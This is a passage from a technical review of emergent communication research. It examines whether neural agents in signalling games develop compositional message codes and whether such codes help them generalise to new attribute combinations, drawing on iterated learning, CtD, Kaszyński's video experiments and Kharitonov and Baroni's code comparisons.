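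The lists produced some recognisable word parts. When messages could be up to ten symbols long, 32% of those for mammals began with the same pair of symbols, and 36% of those for vehicles began with another pair. But the corresponding figure for tools was only 11%.

Some of this structure was there before training. Lazaridou and colleagues had networks with random weights describe the same concepts. The listener did no better than chance, yet similar objects still tended to get similar messages. A network usually turns similar inputs into similar internal states, and similar states often lead to the same highest-scoring symbol. This is the clearest evidence that part of the preference for structure comes from the networks themselves.

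When the inputs are pixels, the same tendency can favour the wrong properties, because pixel distance depends heavily on where an object is. In the game with 20 candidates, the beginning of the message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. This code is systematic, but a researcher who looked only for colour and shape would find little structure in it.

### Making shape matter

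Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, got a more complete code from similar pictures, again with eight colours and five shapes. Their listener sees one picture and decides whether it shows the same type of object as the speaker's. Instead of Gumbel-Softmax or REINFORCE, they used the "obverter" method, which John Batali used in his 1998 simulations. The speaker builds its message one symbol at a time, choosing the symbol that would make it most confident of a match if it were the listener. Only the listener's weights change, and the agents swap roles every round.

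At first, the agents communicated only colour. With randomly paired objects, a listener that knows only the colour is right for 36 of the 40 object types, and accuracy stayed between 90% and 92%. Choi and colleagues then changed the mix of pairs so that 20% had the same colour but different shapes and 30% had the same shape but different colours. The agents then developed messages that described both colour and shape. The table gives some of the most common messages late in training. Messages for red objects could also end in *e* instead of *c*.

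| | box | cylinder | sphere | capsule | ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | aaaac | aaac | aac | ac | c |
| **yellow** | aaaaaa | aaaaa | aaaa | aaa | aa |

The number of *a*s at the start gave the shape, and the ending gave the colour. Messages for blue, white, cyan and magenta objects mostly followed a parallel scheme with *b*s. But the message for a cyan box was twenty *a*s, which fits neither scheme, and *aaaa* could mean a yellow sphere or a green cylinder.

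This code would score poorly on positional disentanglement, because the symbol for red is in fifth place for a box and first for an ellipsoid. Codes that count repetitions may be common. Boldt and Mortensen, in *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, extracted recurring pieces of messages and their meanings from emergent languages, and wrote simple rule-based agents that used them to communicate effectively with the neural networks. They found, by disabling parts of their method, that the languages use repetition as well as order to convey meaning.

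The structure also took time to appear. After 6,940 rounds, the agents in Choi and colleagues' study were right 93% of the time, but each used dozens of names for a single type of object, and the two had no messages in common. By round 16,760, accuracy was 98%, and each type had one to four names, which the agents mostly shared. The researchers would have found no grammar if they had stopped once the agents could communicate.

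In a separate run, Choi and colleagues left five object types out of training. The messages for all but one of these, the yellow ellipsoid, followed the same pattern as those for the trained types. When both agents saw the same held-out type, they recognised the match in eight to ten out of ten trials.

These agents had help developing structure, though. The researchers chose the pairs so that shape mattered, and they limited the vocabulary to five symbols because they had noticed that larger vocabularies made messages harder to analyse. The obverter method also uses one network for both speaking and listening, so an agent has to be able to interpret its own messages.

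### Recent baselines on images

A more direct test comes from a reconstruction system without any of these additions, which Elberg and colleagues used in 2025 as a baseline for their own training method. They ran it from ten random starts on each of two image collections.

| Images | Attributes | Topographic similarity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 6 | 0.244 | 0.002 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 0.133 | 0.001 |

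The channel was large enough for a fully compositional code. No attribute in Shapes3D has more than 15 values, and the speaker had 15 symbols and ten message positions, so using one position per attribute would have left four unused. In MPI3D, the horizontal and vertical positions of the robot arm each have 40 values and would need two symbols, but the whole scene would still fit into nine message positions.

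The scores are in the same range as earlier ones for plain systems, such as Rita and colleagues' 0.22 for attribute lists with a continuously trained listener. Studies vary in how they measure distance, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Elberg and colleagues also score, from 0 to 1, how far each part of a code helps to predict only one attribute. The plain system scored 0.108 on Shapes3D and 0.114 on MPI3D. Beta-VAEs, which are continuous autoencoders designed to separate the properties of their inputs, scored 0.045 and 0.031. The discrete messages separated the attributes better than the continuous codes did, but both scored far below 1.

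Topographic similarity scores are probably low partly because pixel error is biased towards large areas, while the metric gives every attribute the same weight.

### Language models in similar games

Agents built on large language models already know compositional languages, but their own messages aren't always compositional. In a game by Talebirad and colleagues, with eight objects that varied in colour, shape and size, both agents usually settled on lookup tables for whole messages. In one exception, the speaker's notes listed *A* for red, *B* for small, *C* for blue, *D* for circle and *E* for square, although the listener still kept a list of whole messages. Agents that shared a public table of conventions were the most accurate, at 83%, but their topographic similarity was about zero. The experiment used one model and few repetitions. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), by contrast,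 language models that learned and used an initially holistic language gave it some structure.

GlossoGen, a platform for experiments with groups of such agents, has produced more elaborate languages. Schmidt Sciences' *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026) describes a scenario in which a stranger reports a sick alien's symptoms to a distant doctor, who sends back instructions under time pressure. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) reports that in one experiment an English sentence shrank to "@D8fB" over several rounds. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, describe the languages as compositional, able to form new words from parts, and incomprehensible to humans. But the languages emerged only when the agents were strong models, were under pressure to be efficient, and had a break after each round to agree on conventions. The agents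 also started from English, so some of the structure may be compressed English, and the experiments are weak evidence about networks that start from random weights.

### What "arises" can mean

A claim that compositional structure arises can mean that it appears in some runs, in nearly every run, or in only part of the code. Resnick and colleagues found perfectly compositional codes in the best of ten runs at most network sizes, which shows that training can reach such a code without added pressure but doesn't show that it usually does. The two languages that Chaabouni and colleagues tested by shuffling symbols both worked almost perfectly, but only one kept its attributes largely in separate positions. A researcher who had trained only one of them could have concluded either that compositional structure arises or that it doesn't.

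Partial structure is much easier to get. In most of these systems, even untrained ones, similar inputs receive somewhat similar messages, and a code may mark one attribute clearly while leaving the rest entangled. We would expect this from the counts above, since codes with one clean position are 71 times as common as fully compositional ones.

None of the plain systems here developed full structure in nearly every run. The codes that came closest, in the work of Kottur and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues, emerged after changes to the vocabulary, the agents' memory or the choice of pairs. The Shapes3D baseline is the best evidence that more runs would not have helped. Its standard error implies that single runs typically differed from the average of 0.244 by less than 0.01, so an unlucky start can't explain the low score.

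## Training methods that make messages more compositional

A listener with enough time and examples can learn an arbitrary code as well as a compositional one. Iterated learning limits the time or the examples and passes a code to one new learner after another, so codes that are hard to learn under these limits change as they are passed on. Most methods for making messages more compositional build on this idea. Others change the game so that the listener's success depends on single attributes.

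### Why a relearned code becomes regular

In Simon Kirby's original simulations, each learner saw only some of the previous learner's meaning-signal pairs. It then had to produce signals for other meanings too, and the next learner saw some of those signals.

Suppose each learner sees five of the nine coloured shapes. About 71% of random sets of five include every colour and every shape, which is enough to rebuild the rest of a compositional code. A learner of the holistic code who assigns the four unused messages at random reproduces the original code only one time in 24. The compositional code is therefore much more likely to survive being passed to a new learner.

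The changes tend to make the code more regular because learners extend the patterns they find, including accidental ones. In the holistic code, a green circle is *ac* and a green square is *cc*. Suppose a learner sees these two along with the red circle (*cb*), the red square (*aa*) and the blue triangle (*ab*). Only the green objects have messages ending in *c*, so the learner may send *bc* for the green triangle instead of the old *ba*. The messages for all three green objects then end in *c*, which gives the next learner better evidence for the rule. Once rules like this cover the whole code, learners can rebuild it from a few examples and it stops changing.

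The limit on examples can be too low. With four examples instead of five, only 36% of random choices include every colour and every shape, so learners often have to guess part of even a compositional code.

Relearning can also settle on a useless code. If the speaker calls every object *aa*, a learner can copy the code perfectly from one example, so something else has to reward the speaker for telling objects apart. Talebirad and colleagues cite a 2015 argument that compositional structure requires both pressure to communicate and pressure to compress. According to Elberg and colleagues, too much compression leads to degenerate codes, and communication without compression leads to holistic ones.

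Neural versions therefore combine relearning with a communication game. Elberg and colleagues note that in most of them, including their own, the learner can see all the training inputs but can't get enough information from them to copy the language exactly.

### Teaching the code to new listeners

The simplest neural version keeps the speaker and replaces the listener. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, observed that a compositional language is easier to teach than a less structured one. They then trained one speaker with 50 listeners in turn. Every 6,000 training steps, they replaced the listener with one that had random weights, so the speaker had to teach its code again. For comparison, they trained a second speaker with a single listener for the same total of 300,000 steps.

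Periodically replacing the listener puts pressure on the speaker to use a code that is easy to learn. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new listener needs 1,000 steps to learn a regular code and 4,000 to learn an arbitrary one. If a new listener arrives every 6,000 steps, the arbitrary code causes errors during two thirds of training and the regular code during one sixth. With a single listener over 300,000 steps, either code causes errors during less than 2% of training, so the speaker is under little pressure to change.

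Talebirad and colleagues list this ease-of-teaching method among the conditions under which compositional structure emerges more reliably. In 2022 experiments, Rita and colleagues took the idea further by resetting the listener after every speaker update, which nearly doubled topographic similarity.

Li and Bowling's speaker receives the colour and shape of each object as separate parts of its input, so its input is already structured. Resetting the listener favours codes that a new network learns quickly, but adds no information about colour or shape. Whether those codes are compositional depends on the network. Kharitonov and Baroni, who built the sum-and-difference code, dispute that learning speed is tied to compositionality.

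### Alternating imitation and play

Iterated learning in the fuller sense also replaces the speaker. Elberg and colleagues describe its usual neural form as two alternating phases. In the interaction phase, a speaker and a listener get better at the game by playing it, which keeps the code useful. In the imitation phase, a network with fresh weights learns the previous generation's code, which removes what a new network can't easily learn.

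Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, found that iterated learning led to more structured languages. They attribute this to agents learning structured languages faster, an advantage that each generation amplifies.

A small advantage in being passed on intact can make compositional codes common within a few generations. Among the lossless codes for the nine shapes, one in 5,040 is compositional. If a compositional code is three times as likely as any other to pass intact from one generation to the next, the odds in favour of compositional codes among the survivors triple with each hand-over. After eight hand-overs the odds are 6,561 to 5,039, so more than half of the surviving codes are compositional. Real networks distort a code they fail to copy instead of discarding it, and how far the distortions lead towards compositional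 structure depends on what the networks learn easily.

The kind of input matters as well. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) compared ordinary pairs of agents with chains of generations. The pairs never developed a compositional language with any kind of input. In the chains, topographic similarity kept rising across generations when the input was images or concatenated attribute vectors, but not with the other kinds. The researchers ran each condition only once because training took so long, so the difference between kinds of input may partly be luck.

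### What a population adds

A speaker trained with one listener can settle on habits that suit only that listener. With several listeners, such a habit fails with all but one. Kaszyński therefore trains each speaker with three listeners at once and averages its loss over them. He also resets all three listeners at regular intervals, but he reports no runs with resets and a single listener, so his experiments can't show how much the extra listeners contribute.

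Most neural iterated learning passes a code from one single-agent generation to the next. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* instead trains populations of agents that both speak and listen, without human language as a model. A code can then spread within a generation as well as between generations. The paper is about how agents come to share conventions, but a population can share an arbitrary code as firmly as a compositional one.

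### Elberg and colleagues: copying pictures instead of messages

Elberg and colleagues added three things to their plain reconstruction system.

They changed the interaction phase so that the listener rebuilds the picture after every symbol, in the manner of the impatient listener described earlier. The loss is a weighted average over the partial messages:

interaction loss = (1/C) × Σ λⁱ × (pixel error after *i* symbols), for i = 1 to C

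C is the message length, which is ten, and λ sets how much more the later pictures count. With λ = 1, all ten count equally, and with a very large λ, only the last one matters. Elberg and colleagues chose 1.5, which gives the final picture 34% of the weight and the first five together 12%.

This loss rewards speakers for putting useful information early. But pressure for short messages can work against compositional structure, as Elberg and colleagues prove for codes that only have to be short and unambiguous on the training data. In Shapes3D, five positions with 15 symbols each give 759,375 possible messages, enough for all 480,000 scenes. A code with one position for each of the six attributes needs six positions, so the shortest lossless code is not compositional.

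To counter this, Elberg and colleagues rely on the imitation phase. After one pass through the data, they freeze the speaker and the listener and train a student speaker for one pass. In standard iterated learning, the student copies the old speaker's messages. Here it only has to lead the frozen listener to the same picture:

imitation loss = distance between R(S_old(x)) and R(S_new(x))

where R is the frozen listener, S_old the old speaker and S_new the student. Suppose a speaker with four symbols sends *ca* for a blue circle, and the listener would also rebuild a blue circle from *da*. A student that copies messages makes an error if it sends *da*, but a student that copies pictures does not. Only the picture after the last symbol counts, so the student is also free to reorganise the earlier parts of the message. Elberg and colleagues expected this freedom to let generations explore more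 codes and find more regular ones.

The student then becomes the speaker, and the cycle repeats up to 100 times. The listener stays the same throughout, so each new speaker has to adapt to an experienced listener. This reverses Li and Bowling's arrangement, in which the speaker stays and the listener is replaced, and it removes the pressure to teach new listeners.

The third addition pushes the student's messages apart. For discrete messages it amounts to a penalty on matches:

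spreading penalty = β × average share of positions in which two messages have the same symbol

where the average runs over all pairs of pictures in a batch and β sets the strength. Elberg and colleagues show that reducing matches raises a lower bound on an approximate measure of the messages' entropy, so the penalty makes the speaker use its channel more evenly.

Using the channel evenly does not by itself make messages compositional. For the nine shapes and nine messages, the average share of matches is exactly one third for every lossless code, whether compositional or arbitrary. In Shapes3D, the neatest compositional code would leave four of the ten positions constant, and the penalty would count against it because a constant position matches for every pair. If spreading messages helps, it must do so indirectly, through the wider exploration that Elberg and colleagues intended.

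The table gives their results, averaged over ten runs. They tried KoLeo, an existing method for spreading representations apart, in place of their own.

| Training | Topographic similarity, Shapes3D | Final error, Shapes3D | Topographic similarity, MPI3D | Final error, MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reconstruction | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
| Picture after every symbol | 0.270 | 0.238 | 0.137 | 0.015 |
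| Copy the messages | 0.257 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 0.016 |
| Copy the picture after every symbol | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.137 | 0.018 |
| Copy only the final picture | 0.283 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.020 |
| Picture after every symbol, copy final picture, KoLeo | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.147 | 0.020 |
| Picture after every symbol, copy final picture, spread messages | 0.292 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 0.020 |

Most of the gain in topographic similarity came from having the student copy only the final picture. Standard iterated learning, in which the student copies messages, raised topographic similarity by 0.013 on Shapes3D and 0.002 on MPI3D. The full method had the highest score on Shapes3D. On MPI3D it scored slightly below final-picture copying alone, and its final error was a third higher than the plain system's.

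These gains are small in absolute terms. The increase on Shapes3D from 0.244 to 0.292 is a relative gain of 20%, but it closes only about 6% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. On MPI3D, the best gain closes less than 3%. A score of 1 is an unrealistic target for a varied code, but even the perfectly regular language in Conklin and Smith's experiment scored 0.62, and the Shapes3D gain closes only about an eighth of the gap to that score.

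Elberg and colleagues checked some of the differences with permutation tests, which shuffle runs between two methods to estimate how often chance alone would produce as large a gap. On MPI3D, copying the final picture clearly beat copying messages (p = 0.0007). On Shapes3D, the same comparison gave p = 0.26, although the gap was more than four times the standard error implied by the published figures. Individual runs, including those of the plain system, may therefore vary more than the published standard errors suggest.

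Changes in other measures were also modest or mixed. The score for how exclusively each part of a code predicts one attribute rose from 0.108 to 0.112 on Shapes3D and from 0.114 to 0.137 on MPI3D. Synonymy, one of Conklin and Smith's measures of variation, got worse on Shapes3D (from 0.56 to 0.65) and better on MPI3D (from 0.60 to 0.35). Elberg and colleagues saw no clear trend in these measures and argue that the measures suit the setting badly because they assume that each meaning sits in a single position.

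The method has the advantage of supplying very little structure. The networks learn from pixels alone and no loss term uses the attributes, so any structure in the messages comes from the training pressures and the networks. Elberg and colleagues compared several values of λ partly by how compositional the messages were, which lets the true attributes influence the choice of settings, but this is much weaker help than the methods below rely on.

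### Games with several targets

One way to supply more structure is to change the pictures the speaker sees. In an ordinary discrimination game, the speaker sees one red triangle and can succeed by describing any of its details. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) showed the speaker several targets, such as a set of red triangles, along with wrong candidates. The listener had to decide whether each candidate belonged with the targets. Because the targets differ in their details, the speaker has to convey what they have in common.

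*CtD* builds on this game and reports that the highest adjusted mutual information in Mu and Goodman's study was 0.66. This score measures how well messages match descriptions such as "red triangle", corrected for chance. It compares whole messages with whole descriptions, so a holistic code with one arbitrary message per description would score 1. The score is therefore little evidence of whether the messages had meaningful parts.

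### *CtD*: learning the words before the phrases

*CtD* splits training into two steps. In the first, the targets share one concept. The speaker sees, for example, 20 blue objects of various shapes, averages its internal vectors for them, and sends the nearest entry in a learned codebook as a one-symbol message. The listener must then find a blue object among 20 wrong candidates.

Averaging isolates the shared concept. Suppose the vector has one number for each colour and each shape, set to 1 if the object has that property and 0 otherwise. Twenty blue objects of mixed shapes average to 1 for blue, 0 for the other colours and about a third for each of the three shapes. Blue stands out, so the codebook entry can move towards it. With a single blue circle as the target, "blue" and "circle" would be equally prominent. When the researchers reduced the number of targets in this step from two to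 one, the codebook's compositionality scores fell almost to chance.

In the second step, the targets share a combination of concepts, such as blue and triangle. The speaker sends as many codebook entries as there are concepts in the combination, choosing those closest to its averaged vector.

The table compares the codebook system with and without the first step. The best matching score measures how well symbols pair up with concepts. Except for COCO, the figures are averages over five random starts, so they differ slightly from the codebook results in the earlier comparison of channels.

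| Data | Accuracy without first step | Accuracy with first step | Best matching without first step | Best matching with first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THING (lists of five attributes) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| COCO (photographs of everyday objects) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| QR codes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

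The systems often did well without any training on combinations. After the first step alone, accuracy was 1.00 on THING, 0.81 on the coloured shapes and 0.89 on the digit pairs, which is higher than after the second step. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of combining the two losses in the second step partly explains this.

The messages in THING have a positional disentanglement of only 0.05 because the speaker sends an unordered set of symbols. Their bag-of-symbols disentanglement is 0.98, so the code is nearly perfect by that measure, but evaluating positions alone would miss this.

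The QR codes serve as a control. Each one encodes the same kind of five-part description as the objects in THING, but as a pattern of black and white squares in which no area stands for any one attribute. The systems communicated very well about the QR codes using messages that had no readable parts. Two descriptions that differed only in "ceramic" and "leather" received five-symbol messages with no symbols in common. A network can therefore solve the task with a holistic code when the input makes concepts hard to see.

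The results on photographs are much weaker, possibly because the COCO pictures contained one object in the first step and two or three in the second, so the speaker had to recognise its concepts in a different kind of picture. The digit experiments support this explanation, since accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.81 when the first step, like the second, used pictures with two digits. But accuracy on COCO was only 0.83 in the first step, so some of the concepts were probably unclear from the start.

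The first step helped other kinds of channel much less. On THING, it lowered the accuracy of Gumbel-Softmax speakers from 0.99 to 0.74 and of quantised speakers from 0.93 to 0.65. In the first step, the Gumbel-Softmax speakers had learned to use only 15 symbols for the 50 concepts, so they lacked a full vocabulary to combine. On the digit pairs, though, the first step raised their accuracy from 0.36 to 0.80.

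*CtD* achieves its large gains partly by supplying most of the structure in advance. Someone has to sort the pictures by concept, so concepts such as blue and triangle must be known beforehand. The codebook has as many entries as there are concepts, and the message has as many symbols as the combination has concepts. Accuracy and compositionality both decline when the message is longer. The rule for combining symbols is also fixed, since the speaker always sends the nearest entries as a set. The networks learn how each concept looks and agree on a symbol for it without seeing any names, but they don't discover which attributes the world has.

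The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call the sorting a form of supervision and leave finding similar pictures without it to future work. They also suggest that one could choose the message length using a validation set, as long as every description has the same length. Their claim that several targets are crucial for compositional structure is harder to accept as a general rule, because Kaszyński obtained compositional codes from a game with no shared targets.

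### Kaszyński: comparing balls on video

Kaszyński's speakers watch simulated videos in which a ball slides down a ramp and bounces on flat ground. The speed of the slide reveals the ball's friction, and the height of the bounce reveals its elasticity. Each property has five possible values. A speaker describes one ball in two symbols from a vocabulary of five, and the listener reads the messages about two balls and judges which ball is more elastic and which has more friction.

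Kaszyński averages the speaker's loss over three listeners and resets all three every 40 passes through the data. He never resets the speaker, so his method is closer to Li and Bowling's than to the alternating method of Ren and colleagues. He counts a run as compositional if it passes his rather lenient threshold for positional disentanglement.

In further runs, each video's frames are divided among several speakers. With four speakers, each sees two consecutive frames out of eight and sends two symbols.

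| Set-up | Runs | Symbols per ball | Compositional runs | Average positional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker per ball, no resets | 20 | 2 | 20% | 0.31 |
| One speaker per ball, resets | 80 | 2 | 54% | 0.44 |
| One speaker per ball, resets, longer messages | 20 | 4 | 35% | 0.35 |
| Three speakers per ball, resets | 20 | 6 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Four speakers per ball, resets | 80 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
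| Four speakers with randomly assigned frames, resets | 20 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |

Resets with several listeners raised the share of compositional runs from 4 in 20 to 43 in 80, a gap that would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons, but nearly half of the runs with resets still failed. In the failed runs, both positions carried information about both properties, and the speaker used its symbols as evenly as in the successful runs. Training for 400 passes instead of 200 raised the share from 40% to 54%. A lazy speaker with an impatient listener, trained without resets, never produced a compositional code. This agrees with Elberg and colleagues' argument that pressure for efficient messages does not by itself lead to structure.

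Splitting the video between speakers had a much larger effect. Kaszyński's explanation is that each speaker has to compress a partial view on its own, and the listener can combine the messages more easily if each symbol is about one property. The effect persisted when he assigned the frames at random, so it doesn't depend on one speaker seeing the slide and another the bounce.

He also argues that the extra speakers matter, not the extra symbols. To test this, he gave a single speaker four symbols, a condition he called "matched bandwidth", and only 35% of those runs were compositional. But the four speakers together send eight symbols per ball, which allows 390,625 possible messages compared with the control's 625, so the bandwidth was not matched. The result still counts against the idea that more symbols help, since the share of compositional runs fell when the single speaker's message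 grew from two symbols to four. The table has no run in which a single speaker sends eight symbols, which would settle the question.

The set-up also gives the networks several hints. The speaker has a separate head for each position, with two positions for two properties and five symbols for five values, so the channel has the shape of a compositional code before training begins. The questions treat elasticity and friction separately, and the listener has a separate output for each. The speaker's visual layers come from a network that was first trained for 100 passes to answer the same questions with direct access to both videos. Although the speakers never receive property values or any supervision on their messages, as Kaszyński stresses, the loss depends on the answers about each property, so the networks still get information about which two properties matter.

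The heads and the questions were the same with and without resets, so they can't explain the rise from 20% to 54%. They probably made a compositional code possible. When Kaszyński added a third property, damping, and a third message position, the speakers used all three positions mainly for damping instead of giving each property its own position. Damping was the easiest property to read from the video.

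Using several speakers also made messages more compositional on real laboratory footage of dropped objects, where the properties were mass and bounciness. Nine of ten runs with four speakers were compositional, compared with three of ten with two speakers and two of ten with one. But the average positional score with four speakers was only 0.48, and the listener got both properties right 53% of the time, compared with 55% for two speakers and 25% for guessing.

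The questions' contribution is clearest in a test on ordinary photographs. Kaszyński changed the task to a discrimination game in which the listener picked, from five pictures, the one in the same category as the speaker's, such as the same kind of animal. The speakers memorised a code for each category, and on categories they had not seen in training the listener was right 27.5% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Choosing the candidate whose image features were closest to those of the speaker's picture, with no communication, was right 50.2% of the time. When the questions about the same photographs concerned brightness and saturation instead, he again found compositional codes.

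## Do compositional messages help with new combinations?

If one symbol means blue and another means circle, a listener that has learned both should understand a message about a blue circle the first time it receives one. Whether trained networks behave this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the claim being tested. If compositional structure is *necessary*, no pair of networks can handle new combinations without it, so one pair that handles them accurately with an unstructured code refutes the claim. If it is *sufficient*, every pair with a compositional code can handle new combinations, so one such pair that fails refutes the claim. If it is *helpful*, pairs with more structured codes do better on average when everything else is equal. Testing this last claim requires many training runs or an experiment that changes only the code.

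### Variety in the training inputs

Most of the argument goes back to the reconstruction experiments that Chaabouni and colleagues published in 2020. They trained on a random 90% of the possible combinations of attribute values and tested on the other 10%. The speaker and listener were GRUs, which are recurrent networks simpler than LSTMs, with 500 hidden units each. For each input type and channel size, they usually trained ten speaker-listener pairs from different random starts and scored only the pairs that learned the training inputs almost perfectly.

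Accuracy on unseen combinations rose steeply with the number of possible inputs (rank correlation 0.86). With two attributes of ten values each, the networks learned their 90 training inputs but got none of the ten new ones right. With two attributes of 100 values each, they got almost all the new combinations right. It made no difference whether the large number of inputs came from more attributes or from more values per attribute.

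A larger input space also supplies more training examples, so the researchers ran a second test with the number of examples fixed. They drew 10,000 pairs of values from each of three spaces of different sizes and trained on 90% of them.

| Values per attribute | Possible pairs | Partners each value has in training, on average | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 of 100 | 92.7% |
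| 140 | 19,600 | 64 of 140 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 45 of 200 | 22.8% |

Networks have better evidence that a value is a separate part of the input when it appears with many different partners. But this isn't enough when each attribute has few values. With ten values per attribute, the networks see each value with nine of its ten possible partners in training, yet they still fail on new combinations, presumably because 90 pairs are easy to memorise.

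*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) similarly reports that standard networks learn to handle new combinations as their size and training data grow, provided that the training examples cover enough of the space of tasks. So an experiment with a few dozen inputs is weak evidence that networks need special help. Chaabouni and colleagues criticize several earlier negative results for this reason, including those of Kottur and colleagues.

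### Accurate codes without structure

In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 100, many speaker-listener pairs got more than 98% of the new combinations right. Their scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 for positional disentanglement, 0.03 to 0.40 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 0.11 to 0.64 for topographic similarity. Since a pair with a positional score of 0.02 handled new combinations almost perfectly, compositional messages are not necessary for doing so, at least if "compositional" means what these scores measure. The speakers in *CtD* that described QR codes are a more recent example.

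Chaabouni and colleagues also looked for a correlation between structure and accuracy within each of 141 settings. Only four settings had a significant correlation for any of the three scores. With three tests per setting at the 1% level, chance alone would produce about that many.

This evidence against a benefit from compositional messages is weaker than it looks. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.8 to be significant at that level, so a moderate correlation would go undetected in most settings. If one were present everywhere, though, it should have turned up in more than a handful of them. Structure also had little variation to explain, because nearly every pair failed on new combinations in the small input spaces and nearly every pair succeeded in the large ones.

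In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023), Conklin and Smith object to the usual scores. Their objection suggests a different explanation, that the codes may have been compositional in ways the scores missed. They also found that regularity predicts accuracy only early in training, which fits the 2020 result because Chaabouni and colleagues measured only pairs that had finished learning. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* goes further and attributes the missing correlation to a fault in topographic similarity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two disentanglement scores didn't correlate with accuracy either.

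There is better evidence that compositionality is sufficient for generalizing to new combinations than that it is necessary. Chaabouni and colleagues pooled the successful runs from every setting, selected the codes that scored above 0.5 on each measure of compositionality, and counted how many had more than 80% accuracy on new combinations.

| Measure on which the code scored above 0.5 | Share of codes with over 80% accuracy on new combinations |
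|---|---|
| Positional disentanglement | 90% |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 50% |
| Topographic similarity | 11% |

They conclude that positional structure is sufficient, though strictly one code in ten is a counterexample. The pooling also makes the three rows hard to compare. Input size strongly affects accuracy, and topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement both fall as the channel grows. A measure could therefore do badly here because its high scores come mostly from small worlds with narrow channels. The 90% figure is best read as describing typical runs in this game with this kind of network.

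### A code suits a task

Comparing training runs can't isolate the effect of the code, because runs with different codes also have different speakers and listeners. Kharitonov and Baroni avoided this problem by writing the codes themselves and using a program as the speaker, so that only the listener learned.

The inputs had two attributes with 31 values each, and the researchers held out a fifth of the 961 possible pairs. One code put each attribute in its own position, and the other was the sum-and-difference code. Each listener had one of three tasks: rebuilding the two attributes, reporting their sum and difference, or reporting other mixtures of the two. The table gives the results for LSTM listeners, averaged over 20 runs. The training figures are the number of passes through the data that a listener needed to learn its training pairs perfectly.

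| Listener's task | Compositional code: accuracy on new pairs | Compositional code: training passes | Sum-and-difference code: accuracy on new pairs | Sum-and-difference code: training passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the attributes | 0.97 | 5.3 | 0.08 | 20.1 |
| Report sum and difference | 0.06 | 20.1 | 0.97 | 5.5 |
| Report other mixtures | 0.00 | 30.0 | 0.00 | 26.6 |

GRU listeners produced the same pattern, with no mismatched code above 0.10. The results are almost perfectly symmetric because a listener that receives the sum and difference and has to output them only needs to copy its message symbol by symbol, just as the other listener does when it rebuilds attributes from the compositional code. In the mismatched cases, the listener has to learn modular arithmetic, but it memorises the training pairs instead.

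In another experiment, the same researchers trained a listener to recover the coordinates of points in a circle from two-symbol messages. One code gave each point's coordinates on the original axes. The other gave them on axes turned by 45 degrees, so each symbol carried equal information about both original coordinates. The listener learned about equally fast from either code and was about equally accurate on new points. The last layer of a neural network can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy its input, so the entangled code was no harder for this listener on this task.

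How useful a code is therefore depends on the task and the listener. A listener that could do modular arithmetic would have no trouble with the sum-and-difference code, but the LSTM couldn't do that arithmetic.

In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had two language models from different companies play a discrimination game. They gave the models a code that requires arithmetic, which language models can do. The models' weights stayed fixed while a program rewrote their prompts based on their results. Each object was a short string of letters, and each message was a string of binary symbols.

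In the easier game, each object had four letters with eight possible values each, which fitted exactly into a message of twelve symbols, three per letter. The models learned a positional code with a disentanglement score of 0.85. On objects not seen in training, the listener picked the right one of eight candidates 90.6% of the time. A listener that used repeated letters but knew no code would be right 58.9% of the time.

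In the harder game, each object was a string of three letters with six possible values each, and the message had eight binary symbols, one too few to give each letter its own block. One systematic solution is to read the object as a base-six number and write that number in binary. The string 3, 5, 4 becomes 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110. Changing one letter can change symbols throughout the message, and even a perfect version of this code scores only 0.329 on positional disentanglement.

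When Anand and colleagues gave the listener the speaker's rule, with no record of earlier rounds, its accuracy rose from 6% to 96.8%. Finding the rule through play was much harder, and the best version of the original set-up reached only 11.2% on new objects. The models established a shared number code only after the researchers penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept more successful rounds in the listener's memory and trained the speaker first, and even then only in some runs. These models had learned arithmetic long before the game, so the experiment doesn't show how networks that start from random weights would behave. It does separate applying a rule to new objects from discovering the rule from a few examples, both of which a positional code makes easy.

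Based on their results, Kharitonov and Baroni went further and suggested that researchers should perhaps stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly at fast learning, easy transmission and good generalisation.

### One value, three examples

The main reply came from Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*. They accept that no code is special apart from its task, but they don't think the choice of task is arbitrary. The same features recur in many situations and matter for many purposes, so languages are likely to have a word for water and unlikely to have one for "water and the wind is blowing".

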